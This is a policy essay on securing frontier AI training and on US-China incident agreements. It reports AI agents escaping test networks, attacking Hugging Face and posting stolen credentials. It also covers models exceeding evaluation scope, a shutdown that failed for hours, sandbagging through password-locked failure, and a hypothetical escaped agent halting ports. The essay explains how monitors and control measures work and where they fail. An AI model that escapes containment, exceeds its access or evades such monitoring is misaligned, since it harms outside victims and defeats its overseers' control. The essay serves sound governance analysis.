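OpenAI has its strongest models attack the barriers around its training environment to find weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The tests are meant to find such gaps, so finding them is not a sign of failure. It would be more worrying if real training runs kept exposing gaps before the testers found them.

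Two other measures, removing impossible tasks from a test and ending attempts sooner, would cost much less than rebuilding a network and would remove much of the reason to cheat. ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI. However, a task no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible, and evaluators want to know when a new model can solve it.

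Developers can also keep some safeguards on during tests. OpenAI's agents lacked both the filters that block dangerous requests and the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, which tell a model to stay within its task. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An automated reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both measures can allow a model to attack its assigned target, so evaluators could use them and still get a fair estimate of its ability.

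In Anthropic's case, by contrast, someone had given the models internet access by mistake, so they did not technically escape, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring, hardened test environments and stricter controls on training, according to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). For this kind of mistake, though, checking before each run that the machines were offline might have worked as well as hardening the test environments.

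### Monitoring and the power to halt a run

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detection. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

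Monitoring that takes an hour to prompt a response can be too slow. On 11 July the agents first got confidential data out of a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 and posted working production credentials to their message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. Monitoring is therefore most useful when it responds to early, minor violations inside the developer's own network, like those that staff let pass in June.

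In September, the alarm system detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). At the average pace of the agents at Hugging Face, a model could take about 400 actions in two and a half hours.

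OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. Output from leading research models also stops if Control Room breaks down. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to stored permissions that take time to expire, and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. An agent working at the same pace as before could take one or two actions in 35 seconds. Most of the remaining delay in stopping a model comes from deciding to give the order.

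Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to operate the models in a run, so if that computing costs $10 million, monitoring costs about $2 million more. Monitoring also depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. A regulator should still want alarms that respond to actions, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden address, regardless of what the model writes.

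Someone also has to be willing to stop an expensive run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Many companies promise less. Anterola and colleagues report that METR compared 12 companies' safety policies in 2025 and found conditions for halting development in eight and for halting deployment in nine.

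OpenAI promises in its policy to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical, its highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) stresses that the promise is voluntary. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level. It paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs but let others continue under its strictest security rules. That may have been sensible, and the policy allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified its safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides whether those safeguards are adequate, and it has an interest in continuing.

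These controls also have to cover a model's use by the developer's staff. Before release, OpenAI lets employees use a new model outside the isolated network. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on the model's good behaviour at this stage. A law that applied only at public release would not cover this period or the earlier tests.

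### Written safety arguments and outside evaluators

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says structured safety documents should be required before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

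Before the September escape, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Because OpenAI had written both assumptions down, it could identify exactly which one had failed. The assumptions did not include a working shutdown. An outside reader might have asked about that before the run started, which is a good reason to have someone other than the author approve the safety case.

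Outside evaluators can also find faults that a company has missed. OpenAI credits American and British government testers with helping it find and fix security flaws in its products. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is considerably better than a visit of a few days, because the evaluators can see how the company works before anything goes wrong.

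But every outside test creates another opportunity for a model to escape. During one evaluation that began on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of its tests. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Evaluators therefore need the same isolation and monitoring as developers, which a government institute can probably afford more easily than a small non-profit. Developers could help by providing sealed machines for outsiders to run their own tests on.

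### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, which are its parameters, can run the model. The theft affects everyone else much as an open-weight release would, except that the developer and the public may not know it has happened.

Developers can encrypt the weights, reduce the number of employees who can read them, and limit how much data leaves the machines that hold them. Limiting outgoing data helps because the weights are such a large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If its machines can send out only one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to copy it over the network. After the July attack, OpenAI added controls that watch for unusual volumes of outgoing data. The drawback is that researchers with good reasons to move large files have to wait or ask permission.

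Controls on development and release have to work against the model as well as outsiders. In June, agents gained administrator-level control of a service inside OpenAI. When employees use a new model outside the isolated network, OpenAI watches especially for attempts to move data out.

A rival can also steal some of a model's ability without touching the weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Securing the weights does not prevent this, so OpenAI monitors customers' accounts for it after release. Successful theft usually leaves few signs until someone uses the copy, so a regulator should not take a year without detected theft as proof of good protection. Paying skilled testers to try to steal a harmless file the size of the weights would give better evidence.

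### Filters, identity checks and trusted access

Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests. Separate filters block user requests or model actions that look harmful. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes how OpenAI combines refusals with account bans, hired testers and a system that limits some abilities to known partners. After release, OpenAI's investigators look for patterns of abuse across several accounts that a filter checking one request at a time cannot detect.

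Refusals and filters do users almost no harm when the request is clearly criminal. They do much more harm in security work, because a defender analysing an attack and a criminal planning one may send nearly the same text. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this problem in July. Stricter filters would block more attackers, but also more defenders.

Identity checks give developers information that is missing from the request. If a developer knows an account belongs to a hospital's security team, it can allow work that it would refuse a stranger. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak, works this way. The main drawback is for people who are hard to vet, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. Vetting also does not show who is using the account today, as METR learned when someone stole its access key.

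### The limited release of Mythos Preview

The best-known example of trusted access began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit zero-days without help in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries.

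The reasoning is that a flaw helps attackers only until the defender fixes it. If the makers of widely used software get the model first, they can find and repair flaws before criminals have anything as good. This also partly answers the complaint that the programme favours large firms. When Microsoft or Apple repairs its software, a small hospital that installs the update is safer without using the model itself. But the hospital gets no help with software written only for its own use.

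Adding members brings in more defenders but also creates more ways for access to leak. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10% with 20 members and about 53% with 150. A leaked account is less serious than stolen weights because Anthropic can close the account, but only once it notices the leak. The June expansion was reasonable if Anthropic could closely monitor how the new members used their access, and much less so otherwise.

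Even a programme this size is small compared with the number of organisations that need protection. It is also far more restricted than public access. Anterola and colleagues want developers to reduce exposure to 1.5% of what public access normally produces, but the number of members does not show whether the programme meets that target.

### Whether defenders gained time

Defenders gained time if attackers had no comparable model while defenders were making repairs. The best public evidence on this comes from AISI's simulated company network, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, did about as well as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's safeguards kept ordinary customers from freely using that ability, but Anthropic's restrictions alone did not give defenders much of a lead over other developers. In July, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete the simulated attack. By this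 measure, defenders had about three months before anyone could download a model with some of the same ability.

The test is an imperfect guide here because it measures how well a model moves through a weak network, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding unknown flaws. Open-weight models could be further behind in that skill, which would mean defenders had more time.

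Whether three months is enough depends mostly on how fast people install updates. Suppose a software maker repairs a flaw on the first day, and half of the remaining users install the update each month. After three months, 12.5% are still exposed, which is 25 million machines for a program installed on 200 million. Publishing the update can also show attackers where the flaw was, so users who haven't installed it may be in more danger than before.

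Later tests suggest that many flaws remain. In September, five months into the programme, OpenAI reported that Astra had still found new zero-days in its tests. The programme may still have reduced the number of flaws. The same problem appeared on a smaller scale in July, when the agents got back on the internet by another path within two days of OpenAI's repairs to its internal software store.

The limited release therefore probably helped, but the evidence supports a head start of months at most. A better measure of its benefit than the number of flaws members found would be the share of serious flaws that most users had patched before anyone outside the programme found them.

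### Government orders and early access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. But Anthropic disabled them for every customer, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

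The order showed that a government can take a hosted model out of use almost at once without a new law. It was also a very blunt control, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and American defenders lost the models for 19 days along with everyone else. A similar order against Mythos Preview would have cut off Glasswing members in 15 countries during their repairs.

The government also has a gentler method, which is to ask for voluntary cooperation. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence. But *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.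 Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A company has good reason to treat a request as an order when a competitor has just lost two models.

Early access gives officials time to test a model and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, but its weakness is secrecy. Axios reported in August that details of the review were not public, and according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release them in early November. Without published criteria, developers cannot prepare for the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the approved customers are the most careful or the best connected.

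About two weeks after the request over GPT-5.6, a version of that model and an unreleased one attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests. Neither measure covered this, because the government had been controlling who could buy the model and the tests involved no buyers.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law to regulate AI development inside companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based at the companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

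The wait is meant to give people time to find out how a new model behaves before it influences its successors. If a company now produces a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle to nine months, which would slow progress by a third. The slowdown would be smaller if the company did other useful work in the meantime. The wait would not by itself delay release to customers, so it addresses escapes and hidden faults more than misuse.

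David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies have shaped regulation to serve their own interests, often by making it harder for others to compete. The charge deserves a serious answer because safety rules have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller developers. Suppose secure facilities and round-the-clock staff cost $30 million a year. That equals 1% of computing spending for a developer that spends $3 billion, but 50% for one that spends $60 million. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is fairer in this respect because it scales with the amount of computing a company uses.

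However, the proposal would also bind Anthropic, and a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to want the government to have the power to block training. A careful company may also want common rules because, according to Anterola and colleagues, when one developer adopts weaker standards, the others come under pressure to match it. A company can sincerely hold that view and still benefit from the rules it proposes.

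The details of the law matter more than Amodei's motives. The law would be hard to describe as regulatory capture if its duties applied only to models above a published capability threshold, the government paid for testing smaller developers' models, and the evaluators did not depend on the large companies for their income. Sacks would have a strong case if the law instead listed approved companies or let them design their own tests.

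A more difficult objection is that if only American companies waited, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. After the September pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it leads China. Slowing development in both countries at once would require an agreement whose terms each could verify. Without one, a government has to judge whether safer development at home is worth a smaller lead, and the size of that lead is uncertain.

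### How far open-weight models lag

AISI's simulated company network gives three estimates of the gap in cyber skills between open-weight models and the best closed ones.

| Open-weight result | Earlier closed model with a similar result | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026: 11 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: 11 steps | About 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026: 17 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: 16 steps | About 5 months |
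| Kimi K3, July 2026: first full completion | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: first full completion | About 3 months |

The shortest estimate is the weakest because it depends on one success in ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded seven times in ten at about the same time in 2026, so the best closed models were still much more reliable. All three estimates come from one network without defenders. A lag of several months is a fair summary, but the evidence is too limited to plan around an exact figure.

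The lag between closed models and equally capable open-weight models limits what restrictions on closed models can achieve. Suppose a developer cuts a dangerous model's exposure by 98.5% compared with a public release, and an equally capable open-weight model appears some months later. If the restrictions prevent nothing after that, and the potential harm is spread evenly over the year, they prevent about 25% of the first year's added harm with a three-month lag and about 57% with a seven-month lag. These benefits are large if the harm runs to billions of dollars, but they shrink as the lag shortens, unless defenders use the delay to repair their systems.

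Attackers can also choose the least restricted model available. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and wants the United States and China to agree on common limits for what models will help with. Such limits would work for models that companies host themselves, but would do much less about published parameters, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and build it into other software. This is why Anterola and colleagues assume that an open-weight release carries more exposure than public access through the developer.

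The most useful control applies before a developer publishes a model's parameters. The developer can test the version an attacker would have, with the safeguards removed and some extra training in hacking, instead of the version it plans to release. If the tested version exceeds the capability threshold, the developer can offer the model to vetted defenders first and publish the parameters some months later or not at all. The delay harms universities and small companies that cannot afford a commercial service or are not allowed to send it their data.

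Restrictions on open-weight models can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused, and by running it on its own machines, it avoided sending stolen credentials and attack data to another company. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that broad restrictions could raise barriers for poorer countries and widen the technology gap, and prefers rules aimed at clearly defined high-risk uses.

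That objection is strong against a ban on all capable open-weight models, but weaker against a delay for the few that pass a threshold for dangerous capability. GLM-5.2 had no reported completions on AISI's network, so a threshold based on full completions would have left it available to Hugging Face. Kimi K3 had one completion in July, so it would have needed more trials and possibly a delay.

No control can withdraw models that people have already downloaded. Cloud companies can refuse to host known attackers, and courts may hold some publishers liable, but an attacker with suitable hardware needs neither a cloud account nor the developer's permission. For these models, money is better spent on faster updates, tested backups and staff who can disconnect a compromised machine at night. Governments could also pay for defenders in small organisations to use the strongest closed models, since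 that access helps most in the months before open-weight models catch up.

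## Building the threshold into an international agreement

Two governments that agreed on the exact wording of the threshold would still need a procedure for applying it. The procedure would have to specify who declares that an attack has crossed the threshold, what each government must report and how quickly, who checks the facts, which consequences follow automatically, and how a restriction ends.

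### What an agreement has to settle besides the definition

A panel of two experts from each country and a fifth from elsewhere could decide by majority whether a breach has occurred. The victim's government could decide faster alone, but the accused country would have little reason to accept its finding. If both governments had to agree, the accused could block any finding. The governments should choose the fifth member in advance, because they are unlikely to agree on anyone during a crisis. The panel also needs a permanent mandate, so that no government can block its renewal. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, weeks after the investigators had blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for one of them.

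The panel would need investigators who can see records in both countries. Without them, it could only choose between two governments' accounts.

As with the reporting rules for companies, the duty to report should start far below $1 billion. If an AI agent has entered a system in the other country without permission, the agreement should require an alert within 24 hours if the agent is still active or has reached an essential service. All other cases should go in a monthly list. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by late September, often about minor events. If every such case went through a crisis line, officials would soon stop treating its alerts as urgent.

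A government can pass on only what its companies tell it, so a developer that obeyed New York's 72-hour rule could still leave the US government unable to meet a 24-hour deadline. Even a 24-hour rule can produce a late alert if the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's staff linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to their agents on 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese company, a 24-hour rule would have required an alert by 21 July, ten days after the agents got into the production servers.

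Automatic consequences should do little damage if the accusation turns out to be wrong. The agreement could require both governments to preserve records, cut the suspected model off from outside networks, and give the victim any information that helps find and remove the agent. Compensation and lasting restrictions can wait for a finding.

The rule for lifting a restriction affects how honestly countries report incidents. If a restriction lasted until both governments agreed to end it, the victim's government could keep a rival's best model out of use indefinitely, and would have a motive to exaggerate the next incident. If it lapsed automatically after 180 days, the developer could wait instead of fixing the fault. The agreement could instead end a restriction early once outside testers confirm the repair, and otherwise let it lapse after 180 days unless the panel votes to renew it.

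### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The nearest existing step is a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

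China and the United States held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was easier to start because trade officials were already meeting. But trade consultations are an odd place to set up an emergency line, since an alert has to reach people who can disconnect a network at any hour.

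Both governments announced the channel after Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and said the dialogue would next meet "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers instead to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange in the dialogue also in November.

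*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. The Chinese announcement does not use it. For now the term seems to mean the same thing as "AI". But if American officials later took it to mean only the most advanced systems, China could treat an attack by a modest open-weight model as reportable when the United States did not.

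The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because a military that detects an intrusion into its networks may not wait for trade officials to explain it. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

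In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either country could also promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's summary of the plan, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The words "its own models" make this arrangement narrower than it may look. If a Chinese criminal used an American model to attack a Chinese bank, the American developer might have the best evidence, but both governments might consider the case outside the channel's scope.

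A week later, neither government had said what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

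### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted about an hour and left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

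Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration that day, which covered dialogue on nuclear risks. The meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

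The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Breaking into a power company to prepare for later sabotage is a military decision, but few governments would call it a major operation.

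Neither version covers an agent that escapes from a company or a theft by a criminal. The reports from Shenzhen mention no alert threshold for the incident channel. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI session due in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Rival views of what is feasible

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes turning the channel into a permanent institution. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. In the AI version, the two governments would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies,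 and civilian and military cybersecurity staff. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in them.

The maritime talks have a mixed record. In April 2001, when the agreement was three years old, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings did not resume until 2024. Talks that either government can suspend in anger may be unavailable when both need them most. The two countries could reduce this problem by running the alert line separately, with its own staff, so that it stays open when diplomats stop meeting.

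Even so, regular meetings help officials learn whom to call and how far to trust them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* for building that familiarity early. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials also say the talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This more self-interested argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to share less.

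Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow who wants common limits on what models will help with, expects cooperation to start smaller. EconoTimes reports that he suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warns that distrust could hinder progress. If the governments can manage only such exchanges, limits modelled on nuclear arms control are unrealistic for now, because each country would have to give up an advantage and let its rival check that it had done so.

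Supporters of binding red lines, such as the Global Call campaigners, can reply that an incident channel doesn't oblige anyone to prevent incidents. A country could let its developers run the same careless test every month and still comply, as long as it sent a prompt alert each time. That is a good argument for adding duties to the channel, but a binding ban without checks can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

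Britain is trying a route between these positions. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its main attraction is that the United States, China and other countries whose systems AI agents have entered, such as Australia, would all take part in the negotiations. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact is more likely to produce common reporting standards than an enforceable limit.

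Trump's position limits all of these plans. In Shenzhen he said that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's officials had discussed guardrails with China in September while Trump publicly rejected them. He can oppose regulation and still keep a channel that only carries messages, but a promise to send alerts by a deadline would conflict with his position because the government would first have to make American companies report incidents to it.

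Each government also suspects the other of using AI to attack it. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three employees of the US National Security Agency of hacking systems used for the Asian Winter Games, and Chinese security experts said the attackers had used AI. These suspicions make an alert harder to believe, because the government receiving it may wonder whether the sender is disguising an operation as an accident. Sending an alert also reveals what the sender can detect.

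The two governments could probably agree soon on no more than a duty to send prompt alerts about escaped AI agents and criminal attacks. A binding limit looks feasible only for a few targets that neither wants anyone to attack, such as the nuclear command systems in Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

### What inspectors could and could not verify

Nuclear inspectors can count missiles, which are large and hard to move, but an AI model is a file and is easy to move. The table shows what inspectors might establish if both governments cooperated.

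| What they examine | What they could establish | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large computing sites | Location, power use and the approximate number of chips | What the chips are computing, and copies of a finished model elsewhere |
| Test results | That a particular file got a particular score under supervision | A stronger version, or a model that deliberately performs badly |
| Incident records | Whether the victim's records match the developer's | Attacks nobody noticed, and records someone destroyed early |
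| Military cyber tools | Little beyond official statements of policy | What the tools can do, and whether a person approves each attack |

Inspecting computing sites is a much better way to detect the training of AI models than their use. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and enough electricity to be hard to hide, while running it takes far less. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under American licences, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them can barely hold a trillion-parameter model of about one terabyte. That server draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

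Surprise visits would not help much. Suppose a country has 200 suitable sites and hides a forbidden model at one of them. Inspectors who visit 20 random sites each year have a 10% chance of visiting the right one in any given year, and about a 41% chance over five years if the model stays there. But the country could copy the file to another site in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection and delete the original, so inspectors who gave a day's notice would probably find nothing.

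Chip inspections also conflict with American export controls. To declare its computing sites, China would have to reveal any chips that its companies had obtained in breach of those controls, and the United States could use that information to stop further supplies. Some of the sites are in other countries, which would need to take part in an inspection agreement. On 16 November the United States announced limits on Chinese companies' large-scale use of American chips in overseas data centres, including in Malaysia and Singapore.

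Test results are easier to share, but a developer can make a model score below its full ability. It might give the model too few tokens or poor tools, or train it to fail unless the prompt contains a secret password. Fifty-nine failures in a row can rule out a 5% success rate only if the model was performing at its full ability. Inspectors could train the model further to bring out hidden skills, but they would need access to its weights, which a developer will not give to experts from a rival country. A sealed facility in a third country might be acceptable if inspectors could run tests there but take away only the scores.

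The inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A later check would show whether the developer was running the model it had submitted, but not whether it also had a better one.

Military tools are the hardest to inspect because inspection can make them useless. Inspectors can count missiles without weakening them, but if a country shows that its agent can use a zero-day in a rival's power grid, the rival repairs the flaw and the tool stops working. Neither government has much reason to accept such inspections, and a victim usually can't tell from an intrusion whether a person approved it. Any promise about human involvement in military cyber operations would therefore depend mainly on trust and occasional leaks.

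Incident records are the most promising basis for verification, since an accused government cannot easily change records held in the victim's country. They would reveal breaches only after an attack, so an agreement that relied on them could enforce duties to report, preserve evidence and repair faults, but not a capability threshold.

### A $1.5 billion attack across a border

Suppose two countries have agreed to the terms above, including urgent alerts within 24 hours, a panel of five, and a threshold that is met when the low end of an independent loss estimate exceeds $1 billion. A company in Country A is testing an agent on shipping software. The agent escapes its test network and enters a real company that clears cargo for most of Country B's ports. While looking for answers to its test, it corrupts the customs records, which stops the ports. No person approved the attack, which causes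 $125 million a day in lost profits, spoiled goods and repairs for 12 days, or $1.5 billion in total.

By the sixth hour, officials in Country B have seen thousands of rapid actions from rented servers in Country A. They suspect an AI agent, but they don't know who is running it. This evidence justifies a warning but not an accusation, so they use the channel to ask Country A to preserve records and have its developers search for the same traces.

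The process could stall immediately if the duty officer in Country A does not know which company to call or has no power to make it search. The incident could also escalate. Some of the ports supply Country B's navy, so its commanders might treat the shutdown as the start of a military operation and attack the servers in Country A. That would destroy evidence, and officials in Country A who did not know about the escaped agent would think the attack was unprovoked. A message from Country A saying that it did not order the operation and is looking for the source would not be proof, but it might persuade the commanders to wait.

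At hour 30 the developer finds the cargo company's passwords in its agent's files. It stops the agent and tells its government, which has until hour 54 to alert Country B. The alert lists the records the agent changed, and engineers reopen the ports on day 12 instead of day 14, which saves $250 million. The developer's lawyers might have preferred to say nothing until they understood its liability. The agreement should therefore specify that an alert is not an admission of fault, and that a late alert can lead to a penalty even when the attack does not.

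On day 3, Country A cuts the model off from outside networks, as the agreement automatically requires. This step cannot depend on the size of the loss, because nobody knows it yet. Each country also sends the panel digital fingerprints of its records, so that the panel can detect any later changes to them.

The joint investigation takes place in a third country over the next few weeks. Country A fears that Country B's investigators would copy the developer's secrets, and Country B does not want to reveal how it protects its ports, so both show the records to the panel's staff instead of handing them over. The worst likely delay would occur if Country A's defence ministry also used the model and refused to release the transcripts. The panel can't force the ministry to release them, but after 14 days it could proceed with Country B's records and treat the refusal as evidence against Country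 A.

On day 14 the independent estimator puts the damage at between $800 million and $2 billion. The low end is below the threshold, so the panel cannot yet declare a breach, and politicians in Country B accuse it of protecting the developer. This is a second dangerous moment, because Country B might impose trade sanctions on its own and Country A might retaliate. By the end of the third month, the estimator has the companies' accounts and narrows the range to between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion.

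In the fourth month, the panel finds by four votes to one that the attack was autonomous and crossed the threshold. It doesn't treat the attack as Country A's own act, because nobody in the government directed it. The panel keeps the restriction on the model, and Country A must make sure victims can claim compensation. If the developer has only $600 million in assets and insurance, victims are at least $900 million short unless Country A has agreed to cover the rest. Country B gives up its right to retaliate as long as Country A meets each deadline.

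Outside testers confirm in the fifth month that the new test network holds, and the restriction ends about a month before it would have lapsed.

This version goes fairly well because Country A is honest. If its intelligence service had ordered the attack, Country A could use the channel to falsely report the operation as an escaped test. The panel would then ask for transcripts that match Country B's records action by action. A capable intelligence service might be able to forge them, but Country A would still have to accept a restriction on a real model and arrange compensation, which makes lying less attractive.

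The procedure works least well if a criminal in Country A has used an open-weight model, because cutting one copy off from the internet leaves the other copies running. If the police in Country A can't find the criminal, the panel could establish that the attack caused $1.5 billion in damage and still have no model to restrict and nobody to hold liable for the damage.
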